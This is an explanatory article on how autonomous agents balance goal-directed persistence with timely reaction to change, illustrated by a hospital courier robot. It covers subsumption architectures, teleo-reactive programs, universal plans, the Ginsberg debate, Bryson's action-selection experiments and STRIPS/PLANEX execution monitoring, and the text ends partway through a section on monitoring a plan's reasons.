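# Proactive and Reactive Behaviour in Autonomous Agents

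## What proactive and reactive mean, and why they conflict

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly perceives and acts on its environment in pursuit of objectives, without a person directing each step. Examples include delivery robots, programs that monitor a network for faults, and language-model agents, in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions or tool calls based on what it has observed. Most agents must both pursue goals that take many steps, which is proactive behaviour, and respond in time to changes in their environment, which is reactive behaviour. These demands conflict because an agent that holds too firmly to its plan can keep pursuing a goal that no longer exists, while one that responds to every change may never finish a task.

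Researchers recognised the difficulty fairly late. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) recount in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* that artificial intelligence researchers had long studied learning, reasoning and vision separately, expecting that they would be straightforward to combine into a whole agent. During the 1980s, more researchers began trying to build whole agents and found that combining these abilities was harder than expected.

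### The 1995 definitions

The usual vocabulary comes from a survey of that work. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, listed four properties of an agent in what they called the weak sense of the word, the one they expected few people to dispute:

- **Autonomy:** the agent works without anyone intervening directly, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language.
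- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds "in a timely fashion to changes that occur in it".
- **Pro-activeness:** it does not only respond to its environment, but shows goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative".

The word "timely" matters in the third definition. A correct response that arrives after the moment has passed does not count as reactivity.

Autonomy alone does little to distinguish agents from simpler devices. In their survey *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings noted that a transistor would qualify as an autonomous rational agent if nothing more were required. Jennings and colleagues later declined to call a thermostat an agent for a similar reason. A thermostat senses and acts without help, but it lacks flexibility, which they defined as the combination of reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability.

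Reactivity and pro-activeness conflict. Wooldridge gives the fullest argument for this in his textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*. He held that either property is easy to build alone. Programmers produce goal-directed behaviour whenever they write a procedure. The procedure has a pre-condition, which must hold when it starts, and a post-condition, which will hold when it ends and is in effect its goal. This works well for a compiler, but it assumes that nothing in the environment upsets the pre-condition while the procedure runs, and that the reason for running it stays valid until it finishes. Purely reactive behaviour is no harder to build. A thermostat needs two rules, one to switch the heating on when the room is too cold and one to switch it off when the temperature is fine.

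Wooldridge thought it was hard to build a system that combines proactive and reactive behaviour in the right proportion, working through long procedures towards a goal but dropping them once they cannot succeed or no longer matter. He compared the two ways of failing to a manager who stays on a project long after it has become pointless and one who moves between projects without completing any. He judged the problem "essentially still open". Wooldridge and Jennings had already reported in their 1995 survey that designers had many ways of putting a planning component and a reacting component into one agent, but no clean and well-motivated way of controlling how the two interact.

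Proactive and reactive behaviour are each easy to achieve in an environment that suits them, but few useful jobs come with such an environment. A procedure is easy to write when the programmer has already found the plan. When the agent must find its own plan, goal-directed behaviour is hard even in isolation. Jennings and colleagues cite David Chapman's result that planning from first principles is in many circumstances undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can be guaranteed to settle the question. The thermostat is easy because one temperature reading contains everything it needs.

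### Two senses of "proactive"

Under the 1995 definition, a proactive agent directs its behaviour at a goal and begins that behaviour without being asked. A program can do one without the other. A procedure for sorting a list has a goal in Wooldridge's sense, but it does nothing until some program calls it. The Unix program xbiff, which changes an icon on the screen when new email arrives, needs no request each time, but it follows one simple rule and pursues no further goal.

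An imagined scenario at the start of the 1995 survey combines both ideas. A user receives an email saying that a conference has accepted their paper. Without being asked, their digital assistant consults travel databases and soon presents the cheapest and most convenient options. This proactive behaviour was a response to an event, but unlike xbiff, the assistant had to arrive at the goal itself, because the email contained no instruction to look for travel. Wooldridge and Jennings thought that truly autonomous agents would have to generate goals in this way, when the situation demands it or an opportunity arises, and said that very little work had yet been done on how. Payne's (2013) lecture slides, *Intelligent Agents*, likewise describe pro-activeness as generating and attempting to achieve goals, and add the recognition of opportunities.

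Behaviour is proactive in the full sense when it is directed at a goal and the agent starts it on its own initiative, not merely in response to an event. The conflict with reactivity comes from holding to a goal over many steps. It can be severe even in a robot that only carries out the jobs on its list and never volunteers anything. Acting unasked raises the separate question of whether anyone wanted the help.

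### A courier robot and its environment

A hospital courier robot collects blood samples from the wards and drives them to the laboratory, which must receive each sample by a deadline. Staff close corridors, sometimes for two minutes, sometimes for the afternoon. Urgent requests arrive by radio while the robot is already carrying something. It also has to return to the charging dock before its battery runs out. Delivering a sample is a goal to reach an end state. Keeping the battery charged is a maintenance goal, which requires the agent to keep a condition true and is never finished.

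The robot runs a loop: it perceives, decides, acts and starts again. Wooldridge wrote the loop as three functions:

- *see*: S → P turns the state of the environment into a percept, which is whatever the sensors report.
- *next*: I × P → I combines the agent's internal state, its memory, with the new percept to give an updated internal state.
- *action*: I → A picks an action on the basis of that internal state.

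For the courier, *see* turns a shut fire door into a pattern of range readings, *next* marks the corridor as blocked on the stored map, and *action* sends a command to the wheels. A purely reactive agent, in Wooldridge's terms, has no memory and maps the present state directly to an action, *action*: S → A. The difficulty is that these functions take time to compute, which the notation doesn't represent.

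The loop is harder to get right in some environments than in others. Wooldridge adopted Russell and Norvig's classification of environments, and three of the properties it uses matter most here.

*Accessibility* is how much the agent can observe. In an accessible environment, it can get complete, accurate and up-to-date information. More recent teaching material, such as Payne's slides, calls such an environment "fully observable". The hospital is not accessible, because the robot gets the same readings whether a door at the far end of the building is open or shut. In the notation, two states s₁ and s₂ differ but *see*(s₁) = *see*(s₂), so *action* cannot distinguish them from that one percept.

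*Determinism* means that an action has a single guaranteed effect. Wooldridge modelled an environment as a function from a state and an action to a set of possible next states, and the environment is deterministic if that set always has exactly one member. The courier's call for a lift has no guaranteed effect, because a porter may be holding the lift on another floor. A complex enough environment is unpredictable to the agent in practice, even if it is strictly deterministic.

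*Dynamism* is change that the agent did not cause. Other agents are one source of it, and the main one in a hospital. Its effect depends on the speed of change relative to the agent's speed. A robot that can replan in a second can easily handle a corridor that closes twice an hour, but one that needs forty minutes cannot. Dynamism also determines how often the agent has to sense its environment. *Environments and Problems*, a set of University of Miami course notes, makes this point about sensors in general.

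Suppose the courier leaves a ward at 10:00 with a sample due at 10:30, on a route that takes ten minutes. At 10:03 it reaches a fire door that staff have just shut. A robot that only executes its plan waits there past the deadline, even though an open twelve-minute detour would have delivered the sample by 10:15. The goal can also become outdated. If a doctor cancels the test at 10:05, the same robot will still use time and battery on a delivery nobody needs.

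In *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues described how a similar failure could affect Milou, a robot in a food factory that fetches potato crisps from two rooms and takes them to a quality-control laboratory. If Milou could not detect during execution that a plan had failed, it would circle outside a closed door forever. They reasoned that this would happen but did not report a run of it. In the simulated run they reported, the system noticed the closed door, put the other room first and came back to the difficult one later. This one simulated scenario illustrates the problem and a possible solution, but it does not show how often either would occur in a real building.

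The opposite failure can happen even when every door is open. The courier leaves at 10:00, but every four minutes an urgent request comes in from a ward about ten minutes' drive away, and the robot always turns towards the newest one. By 10:30 it has changed direction seven times without reaching any ward. The first sample is late, seven wards are waiting, and the robot has used half an hour of charge. Each turn could be defended when the robot made it, since each new request may well have been more urgent than the last, but together the turns stopped it from reaching anyone. Researchers who study when agents should reconsider their plans call designs near the two extremes bold and cautious, respectively.

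### Where the conflict comes from

In theory, an agent does not have to trade persistence against responsiveness. If it had unlimited computation and full observation, it would always take the action that was best in the long run, and that choice would already take into account how to respond to a closed door or an urgent call.

The theory behind this is the theory of perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant so as to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. (Expected utility is the value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.) The important detail is what the value attaches to. In the version set out in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), a performance measure U scores whole sequences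 of environment states, and the optimal agent function is the one with the highest expected score:

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E), where V(f, E) is the expected value of U when the agent follows f in the environment E.

Because U covers sequences, f_opt cannot be short-sighted. A courier following f_opt would turn aside for an urgent request only if the gain outweighed the added risk to the sample on board, taking into account its battery and the requests likely to come in the next half hour. It would never switch tasks needlessly or keep waiting at a door when another action was better. From outside it would look like a very good reactive system, because it would have a response ready for every change. A policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state or observation, can therefore be reactive in form and still account for long-term consequences.

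The argument assumes that somebody has supplied a sensible U and a sound probability distribution over environments. If U gives no weight to lateness, a robot with unlimited computation will maximise U and still be late.

Real agents don't have this option because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time. Russell and Subramanian argue that, for this reason, perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments. In their formal model, an agent that is still thinking outputs a null action, and the environment moves to its next state regardless. While the courier stands in a corridor working out the ideal route, it makes no progress along any route and the deadline gets closer.

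In Wooldridge's account, an agent begins reasoning from a description of the world at time t₁. At t₂ it finishes and selects an action *a*, which was optimal at t₁. If the world has changed in between, *a* may no longer be optimal, or even close to it. A designer can ignore this gap only when t₂ − t₁ is negligible. Such an agent achieves calculative rationality, meaning that it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started reasoning. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long.

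The gap can grow quickly with the size of the job. If the courier compares every possible order of ten stops, it has 3,628,800 orders to examine, which takes under four seconds at a million a second. With fifteen stops there are about 1.3 trillion orders, which take fifteen days. Better algorithms greatly reduce those figures, but Jennings and colleagues point out that unconstrained search over possible decisions grows exponentially with the complexity of the task, so there is always a somewhat larger job for which the answer comes too late.

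Partial observation can cause mistakes, but it does not by itself make proactive and reactive behaviour conflict. Russell and Subramanian note that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, since the agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs. An infinitely fast courier with poor sensors could therefore still drive to a shut door. That would be a mistake only in hindsight, because the courier would already have weighed the chance that the door was shut, the length of the detour and whether to go and look first. In a slow robot, however, poor sensing and slow computation make each other worse. Parsons and colleagues point out that a real robot never simply believes that a door is open or closed, but has a degree of belief based on its sensors. Every doubtful door adds cases to consider, and the sensor readings get older while the robot considers them.

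One remedy is for the agent to reason about its own reasoning, and think further only when the likely improvement is worth the delay. Russell and Subramanian call the ideal form of this metalevel rationality, but they are doubtful about it because deciding whether to calculate also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. Simple approximations do help, such as fixed limits on how far a chess program looks ahead. But according to *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a paper written for *Philosophical Studies*, the detailed principles proposed for when an agent should reopen a decision are still either too task-specific or too demanding to compute.

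Russell and Subramanian proposed that designers optimise an agent's program rather than its individual actions. They called an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well in its environment as any program that its hardware can run. They showed how to construct such agents for a simple class of machines and illustrated the results with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. By this standard, a crude rule that produces a route in a tenth of a second can beat a planner that finds the perfect route a minute too late. The approach also allows designers to do part of the computation in advance, before the robot faces a deadline.

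## Reactive control: choosing actions without planning at run time

In reactive control, the designer, or a program that runs before the agent starts work, decides what the agent should do in each kind of situation. At run time, the agent only recognises its situation and takes the matching action. It does not search through possible futures, so it can respond quickly even if working out the rules took weeks.

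Reactive control gained support in the mid-1980s, in opposition to the usual way of building robots. Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that most AI researchers then divided a mobile robot's control system into a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. The sensing system turned raw sonar or camera data into a model of the world, the planner used the model to make a plan, and the execution system carried out the plan. A change in the world affected the robot's behaviour only after passing through all three systems, so slow planning delayed the robot's response.

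### Brooks's layers and Pengi

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986) divided the control problem into eight levels of competence, based on what the robot should visibly do. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders about without hitting anything, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. The higher levels add map-building, planning and reasoning about objects. Brooks built and debugged a complete control system for level 0, then left it unchanged while he added the next layer on top. He called the design a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one.

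Each layer consists of small modules that run at their own pace and send each other messages over fixed wires. A module is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a short list of states and moves between them when messages arrive or time runs out. There is no shared memory and no central module in charge. A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways:

- **Suppression** acts on a module's input. A wire from the higher layer blocks the usual messages for a set time and feeds in its own messages instead.
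- **Inhibition** acts on a module's output. It blocks whatever the module sends for a set time and puts nothing in its place.

In level 0, a module called Sonar turns the readings into a map of nearby obstacles. Feelforce treats each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away and adds up the forces. When the total is large enough, Runaway sends a command to Turn, which rotates the robot and passes the command on to Forward. Separately, Collide halts the robot if anything is directly ahead. The robot therefore stands still in an open space and moves away when something approaches.

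Level 1 adds Wander, which picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid, which combines that heading with the push from the obstacles. The combined heading usually points roughly in the direction Wander picked but turns away from anything in the way. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at the input to Turn. Collide still halts the robot if the combined heading leads it into something.

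Level 2 adds a destination. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. The headings that Pathplan then sends to Avoid suppress those from Wander. Avoid may push the robot off course, for example when a person steps in front of it, so a module called Integrate adds up the robot's actual movements from its wheel readings, and Pathplan uses the total to steer back towards the destination. The robot does this without making a new plan.

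Brooks tested the design in simulation and on a real robot, later known as Allen, which was about 17 inches across and carried a ring of twelve sonars. Most of its computing ran on a separate machine connected by radio. With level 0 alone, two people could herd the robot through doorways or between rows of disk drives. With level 2, it headed for the most distant point in the room and usually got there even when people walked across its path. Sometimes a sonar error placed the destination behind a wall, and the robot stopped where attraction to the goal and repulsion from the wall roughly balanced, until the Whenlook module detected that it was idle and began a new search.

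The robot did not collide with anything in several hours of operation, although Brooks noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or compare the robot with one that plans, so it shows that the design can work but not that it works better than planning. The robot also wasn't purely reactive in Wooldridge's sense of having no memory, because Integrate stored how far the robot had travelled.

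Philip Agre and David Chapman took a similar approach in Pengi (1987), a program that played an arcade game in which a penguin dodges bees and crushes them with sliding blocks of ice. Oddly Influenced's *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain* describes Pengi as playing without any "big picture" representation of its environment. Pengi identified things by their role in what it was doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me", instead of giving each bee its own name, so one rule could apply to whichever bee was chasing the penguin. This way of limiting the number of rules became important when critics asked how large a reactive system would have to be.

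### Teleo-reactive programs

It is hard to tell from a diagram of Allen's wiring what the robot is trying to achieve. Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted programs that react continuously but have an explicit goal. In *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), he called them teleo-reactive, "teleo" for the goal and "reactive" for the response to changing circumstances.

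A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of rules, K₁ → a₁, K₂ → a₂ and so on, where each K is a condition and each a is an action. The agent performs the action of the first rule whose condition holds. An action can be *durative*, meaning that it continues for as long as its rule is the first whose condition holds. "Move forward" is durative, while "move forward one metre" is not. The agent continuously evaluates all the conditions, including those in any program that called this one, so a higher-level program can take back control at any moment. In ordinary programming, a procedure that calls another must wait for it to finish unless the programmer has provided an interrupt.

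The programmer works backwards from the goal. K₁ is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. K₂ is the weakest condition under which performing a₂ for long enough will normally bring about K₁. Each later action should bring about some condition higher in the list, which Nilsson calls the regression property. A program is complete if at least one of its conditions always holds. A program with both properties is universal, and it will always reach its goal as long as sensing and action work without error. Errors only delay it, provided that they don't happen too often. A lucky accident can let the agent skip straight to a higher rule.

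A program for the hospital courier might look like this:

1. The laboratory has the sample, or the doctor has cancelled the test → do nothing.
2. The robot is at the laboratory with the sample → hand it over.
3. The robot has the sample and the main route is open → drive along the main route.
4. The robot has the sample and the detour is open → drive along the detour.
5. The robot has the sample → radio the porters to open a door.
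6. The robot is at the ward → load the sample.
7. In any other case → drive to the ward.

In the earlier example, the courier left the ward at 10:00 on the ten-minute main route and reached a shut fire door three minutes later. Under this program, rule 3 is the first true rule until the robot finds the door shut. Rule 4 then applies, and the robot turns onto the twelve-minute detour. It reaches the laboratory at 10:15, where rule 2 applies, and after the handover rule 1 applies and it stops. A cancellation at 10:05 would have made rule 1 true and stopped the robot at once. The robot never has to construct a new plan, because the programmer has already considered closed doors and cancelled tests.

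Rule 5 shows why the regression property matters. Without this rule, a robot that had the sample but found both routes shut would fall through to rule 7 and drive back to the ward. The program would still be complete, since some rule would always apply, but the robot would be moving away from its goal.

A robot that follows this program can still fail by responding too much. Suppose staff reopen the fire door at 10:06 and the robot receives the news by radio. The condition of rule 3 becomes true again, so the robot turns round, even though nine minutes remain on the detour and the main route would now take ten. If staff shut the door just as the robot gets back and reopen it three minutes later, the robot sets off on the detour and turns round again. This could continue past the deadline. Nilsson's paper contains two possible remedies. The conditions can include hysteresis, so that a small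 or brief change does not switch the action. The program can also be a tree with several paths to the goal, in which the robot follows the true condition with the lowest estimated cost. At 10:06, that would keep the robot on the detour.

Keeping the battery charged is a harder problem. A new rule at the top of the list could send the robot to its dock whenever the charge is low, but driving to the dock does not bring the sample closer to the laboratory, so the list would lose its regression property. Nilsson assumed that each program had a goal to achieve, and left open how it could also keep certain conditions true while it worked and how it should choose between conflicting goals.

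Nilsson's group tried the programs on simulated robots that built structures out of bars. When another robot completed part of a structure, the first robot carried on from there. The group also wrote programs that had a real robot follow walls and corridors, and the robot coped with people in the hallways and with deliberate attempts to confuse it. The paper reports no success rates. It does report that, because the programs were robust, they sometimes worked well despite containing errors, and these errors caused trouble only when the programs became parts of larger ones.

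Teleo-reactive programs waste computation because most of the conditions an agent evaluates are irrelevant at any given moment. Nilsson recommended them only where the world changes slowly compared with the time needed to check all the conditions. He thought they would fit best in the middle of a larger architecture, below a layer that chooses goals.

Behaviour trees, a later and related method, are common in computer games and robotics. The program repeatedly works through a tree from its root, and each node returns "success", "failure" or "running". A "fallback" node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running, much like scanning a teleo-reactive list from the top. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails.

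### A table for every situation

In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed universal plans, which prepare an action in advance for every situation an agent could be in. His example was a world of toy blocks in which a baby wanders about, knocking down or moving the blocks. An ordinary plan would fail as soon as the baby interfered, but an agent with a universal plan would look up the action for the new arrangement and continue.

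Such a table is a policy, so it can allow for distant consequences even though it refers only to the present situation. A standard theorem about Markov decision processes makes this precise. A finite Markov decision process has the following parts:

- a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A
- a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

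"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The process is fully observed if the agent always knows which state it is in. With discounting, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

For any finite, fully observed process with discounted reward, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. No other way of behaving gives a higher expected total, even if it uses a perfect memory of everything that has happened. The reason is that the best achievable value V\*(s) from each state satisfies

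V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The optimal policy picks, in each state, an action that achieves this maximum. The history gives no further help because it has no effect on what can happen next.

Suppose the courier is at a junction where it can drop off some trays now for a reward of 2 or deliver a sample three steps later for a reward of 10, but not both. With γ = 0.9, the delivery is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the action in the table is to go to the laboratory. With γ = 0.5, the delivery is worth only 1.25, so the action is to drop off the trays. In both cases the robot just looks up one action at the junction, because whoever computed the table had already compared the immediate and future rewards.

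A reactive rule can therefore serve a distant goal if foresight went into making the rule. The theorem also requires the state to include everything relevant, which for the courier means its battery level and the time remaining as well as its position. If the robot cannot see whether a distant door is open, the process is no longer fully observed, and the best action may depend on what the robot remembers. If the designer's model of the hospital was wrong, the robot will follow a policy that is optimal for the model but may not be optimal for the real hospital.

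The actions in the table also have to lead to the goal when followed one after another. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) gives an example where they don't. In everyday terms, an agent has to turn on a lamp and can also flip an unrelated switch. When the switch is up, its planner returns the plan "push the switch down, then turn on the lamp", and when the switch is down, "push the switch up, then turn on the lamp". Either plan would work if carried out in full, but an agent that takes only the first step and then checks the state again will flip the switch forever. Jonsson and Backstrom prove that a table built from the first steps of shortest plans avoids this, because each step leaves one fewer to go.

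### Ginsberg's objection and the replies

These results don't show that the table will fit in a computer's memory. If the courier's table covers 100 locations, 20 battery levels, 30 possible values for the minutes left before the deadline, and ten corridors that can each be open or shut, it needs 100 × 20 × 30 × 2¹⁰ entries, or about 61 million. Each additional corridor doubles the number of entries.

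This was Ginsberg's main objection in *Universal Planning* (1989). He allowed the designer to replace the table with a circuit of simple logic gates, which could be much more compact, and asked how large the circuit would have to be. An agent with *n* sensors that each read 0 or 1 can face 2ⁿ situations. If it has *a* primitive actions and can take any combination of them, there are (2^a)^(2^n) possible universal plans. There are at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits with *g* gates, because there are 16 types of two-input gate and each connection can start from any gate or sensor. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size.

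An agent with twenty sensors can face 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 situations. Even if it only decides whether to take a single action, there are 2^1,048,576 possible plans. By the formula, circuits need about 31,000 gates for there to be as many circuits as plans. The number of gates rises to about 20 million with thirty sensors and about 15 billion with forty. Ginsberg concluded that the size of a universal plan will in general grow exponentially with the number of sensors.

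The counting argument is sound, but it concerns typical plans, which are random assignments of actions to situations. A useful plan has more structure. The courier's seven rules cover every situation the robot can meet, however many sensors it has, because each rule depends on only a few of the sensors. Ginsberg recognised that some plans could be compact, but thought that supporters of universal plans had to show that real tasks had compact plans, and that they had not done so.

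Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements. Nilsson had found a universal plan for this, but it relied on special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. In Ginsberg's view, these sensors were doing the planning. He also returned to Schoppers's example of the baby. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a person may carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The right response can depend on many details, including whose baby it is, and a compact table is unlikely to cover them all.

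*AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) printed Ginsberg's article with replies by Schoppers (*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*) and Chapman (*Penguins Can Make Cake*), and a rejoinder by Ginsberg. According to Jonsson and Backstrom, Schoppers defended universal plans during the debate largely by arguing that planning problems are not random and that designers can exploit their regularities to keep the plans small. In his reply, Chapman described Blockhead, a system similar to Pengi that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently, and denied that Pengi was an approximate universal plan.

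Blockhead disproves the claim that a reactive system cannot solve the fruitcake problem, but the broader question depends on how much of a problem perception is allowed to solve. If the agent's perceptual system can pick out the block that matters next, the agent needs few rules after that. Chapman could describe this step as careful looking, but Ginsberg could object that it is hidden planning.

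The two sides also agreed more than the titles of their articles suggest. Ginsberg thought fast approximate plans were suitable for video games and walking, and he said planning ahead for all the reasonably likely contingencies could be practical. He objected to the idea that an agent could handle unlikely events without planning. Nilsson had already suggested including "plan" among the actions in the table. Ginsberg accepted this as a way round the problem, although he thought it reduced the table to a store of ready-made plans.

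Jonsson and Backstrom later addressed part of the dispute formally. They proved that, for some families of planning problems, no universal plan can be both small and fast and still always reach a reachable goal, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Small and fast here mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof shows that a plan that met all these conditions would give an efficient method for solving a class of logic puzzles that researchers believe to be hard. The result holds even when no action ever undoes the effect of another, and however the table is compressed.

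A designer can avoid the problem by giving up either small size or speed. An exponentially large table can be quick to search. A small program can plan from scratch at every step and output only the first action, but it may take exponentially long. This is a worst-case result, so a small, fast program may still exist for a particular hospital. However, a designer cannot count on finding one for every task.

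### Kirsh, Brooks and the need for representation

In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that explicit models of the world get in the way, and that it is better to use the world as its own model. A robot doesn't need a stored description of the room if it can look at the room. Brooks had moved further from conventional AI since his 1986 paper, which called map-making crucial and gave maps a layer of their own.

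David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, replied the same year in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* He accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity can go on without reasoning or concepts if the creature's perception is well tuned to its task. But he argued that for some tasks, concepts are either necessary or make the problem much easier to compute. Some of these tasks depend on things that are outside the range of the senses or have not happened yet. Others require the agent to predict what people will do, use advice, or apply in one setting what it learned in another.

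A porter might tell the courier robot at 9:00 that the east corridor will close at 10:00. At 9:55 the corridor would still look open, so the robot would have to remember the message to choose the right route. One stored bit would be enough for this, and Brooks's own robot stored that much. But the robot would also need to know how the closure affects lift access, the return journey and, if the work overruns, tomorrow's deliveries. A designer could wire in each consequence separately, but Kirsh argues that this becomes unmanageable as the uses multiply, and that a general representation of the closure would serve them all. That seems right for an agent that takes instructions in language. Brooks's position remains strong for tasks such as avoiding obstacles, where a stored map may be out of date by the time the robot uses it.

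### How much should a reactive agent attend to at once?

Researchers who built reactive systems also disagreed among themselves about whether every part of an agent should be active all the time. Many held that it should, so that the agent never misses a relevant change. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested this view against a system designed to ignore part of its environment.

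She used a simulated world that Toby Tyrrell had built for comparing ways of choosing actions. The agent is a small animal that has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards, groom itself, sleep in its den and reproduce. Its perception is poor and often wrong. Its score is the number of times it mates in its lifetime, so it has to stay alive and also mate when it gets the chance.

Tyrrell compared five designs and recommended his own, the Extended Rosenblatt and Payton architecture (ERP). In ERP, every component constantly evaluates its own relevance, and all of them contribute to the final decision. The animal can therefore choose a compromise, such as a direction that leads towards food and away from danger. Bryson's system, Edmund, checks its main drives on every cycle, in order of priority. Once it has selected a drive, it follows only one branch of the plan below it. A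 predator can therefore interrupt mating, but food on the way to a mate does not affect the route.

Bryson developed Edmund's animal over three weeks. An early version that only pursued mates lived less than half a day on average, but still mated slightly more than twice. She added other behaviours one at a time, watched the animal to find its mistakes, and tried random values of six thresholds in 4,400 simulations. The best set of values raised the animal's average score by 25 per cent. The final comparison used more than 6,000 simulations in Tyrrell's standard world and three variants, and Bryson repeated it in worlds with much less food.

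| World | Edmund, normal food | ERP, normal food | Edmund, scarce food | ERP, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 (altered perception) | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 (poorer navigation) | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 (altered movement and energy costs) | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, Edmund scored 11 to 19 per cent higher than ERP in three of Tyrrell's four worlds, but ERP scored clearly higher in the third variant. Across all four, the difference was not statistically significant. With scarce food, Edmund's overall lead was significant, and in the second variant it mated more than twice as often as ERP. Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds to set, most of them at one of four standard values, while ERP had 264 weights.

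Bryson concluded that keeping the design manageable can matter more than keeping the agent fully reactive. The results support this for her task, but Edmund had some advantages in the comparison. Bryson had ERP's scores as a target, as she acknowledged, and she revised Edmund after seeing it lose in the third variant. ERP ran with Tyrrell's original code, even in the scarce-food worlds, which he had not designed it for. A better-tuned ERP might have scored as well as Edmund, although tuning it would have required adjusting ten times as many numbers.

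## Executing a plan while the world changes

Unlike a purely reactive agent, which has no plan, an agent that plans ahead has to check whether its plan is out of date, because the plan rests on a description of the world that may no longer be true. One safeguard is to make a new plan after every action. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, agreed that this would remove many of the difficulties of carrying out a plan, but judged it too inefficient. They wanted a program that would skip steps that had become unnecessary, repeat steps that had failed, and call the planner only when neither was enough. Such a program has to check during execution whether the conditions a plan relies on still hold, which researchers call execution monitoring.

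### Triangle tables

Fikes and colleagues worked with Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. A program called STRIPS made the plans and another, PLANEX, carried them out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a first version of PLANEX. STRIPS represented each action by the conditions that must hold beforehand, the facts the action makes true, and the facts it makes false. From these descriptions the system could work out which of a step's conditions held at the start and which ones an earlier step had to bring about.

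A triangle table records the answer. Suppose the hospital courier plans to load a sample at the ward, drive to the laboratory on the main route, and hand the sample over. Leaving out effects that no later step uses, its table would be:

| What needs the condition | True at the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 | Made true by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: load the sample | Robot at ward; sample at ward | | | |
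| Step 2: drive to the laboratory | Robot at ward; main route open | | | |
| Step 3: hand the sample over | | Robot has sample | Robot at laboratory | |
| The goal | | | | Laboratory has sample |

To carry on from a given step, the robot needs more than that step's own row. It could drive to the laboratory without the sample, but step 3 would then fail. Fikes and colleagues therefore defined the *kernel* of each step as everything that must already be true for the plan to work from that step to the end. It includes the conditions of the later steps, except for those that the remaining steps will bring about themselves. The courier's kernels are:

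1. The robot and the sample are at the ward, and the main route is open.
2. The robot is at the ward with the sample, and the main route is open.
3. The robot is at the laboratory with the sample.
4. The laboratory has the sample.

PLANEX checks the last kernel first and works backwards until it finds one that is true. It then performs the matching step and checks again. If the sample slides off the tray before the robot leaves the ward, kernel 2 is false but kernel 1 is true, so the robot loads the sample again. A monitor that checked only the driving step's row would have sent the robot off without the sample. If a nurse carries the sample to the laboratory, kernel 4 is true and the robot stops. If staff close the main route before the robot leaves the ward, no kernel is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan.

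This works much like the teleo-reactive programs that Nilsson proposed two decades later, except that a planner supplies the conditions. PLANEX could also adjust a plan slightly, because it stored the plan with variables in place of particular rooms and doors. If Shakey was crossing one room to reach another and found the second door locked, PLANEX could sometimes fill in the variables differently and send the robot through a fourth room without replanning.

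Between actions, PLANEX compared its kernels with the robot's stored model of the world. It therefore missed any change that the sensors missed, and could be slow to detect one that happened during a long action. Turning sensor readings into statements such as "the main route is open" is a hard problem in itself. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, which describes the monitor of a later planning system, avoids this problem by assuming that new information already arrives in that form.

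### Monitoring the reasons for a plan

A triangle table shows what a plan needs but not why the planner chose it. Suppose the courier's planner chose the ten-minute main route only because the service lift, which would cut the journey to six minutes, was out of order. If engineers repair the lift, no kernel changes, because no step of the plan uses the lift, so the robot will carry out a plan that still works but is no longer the best one.

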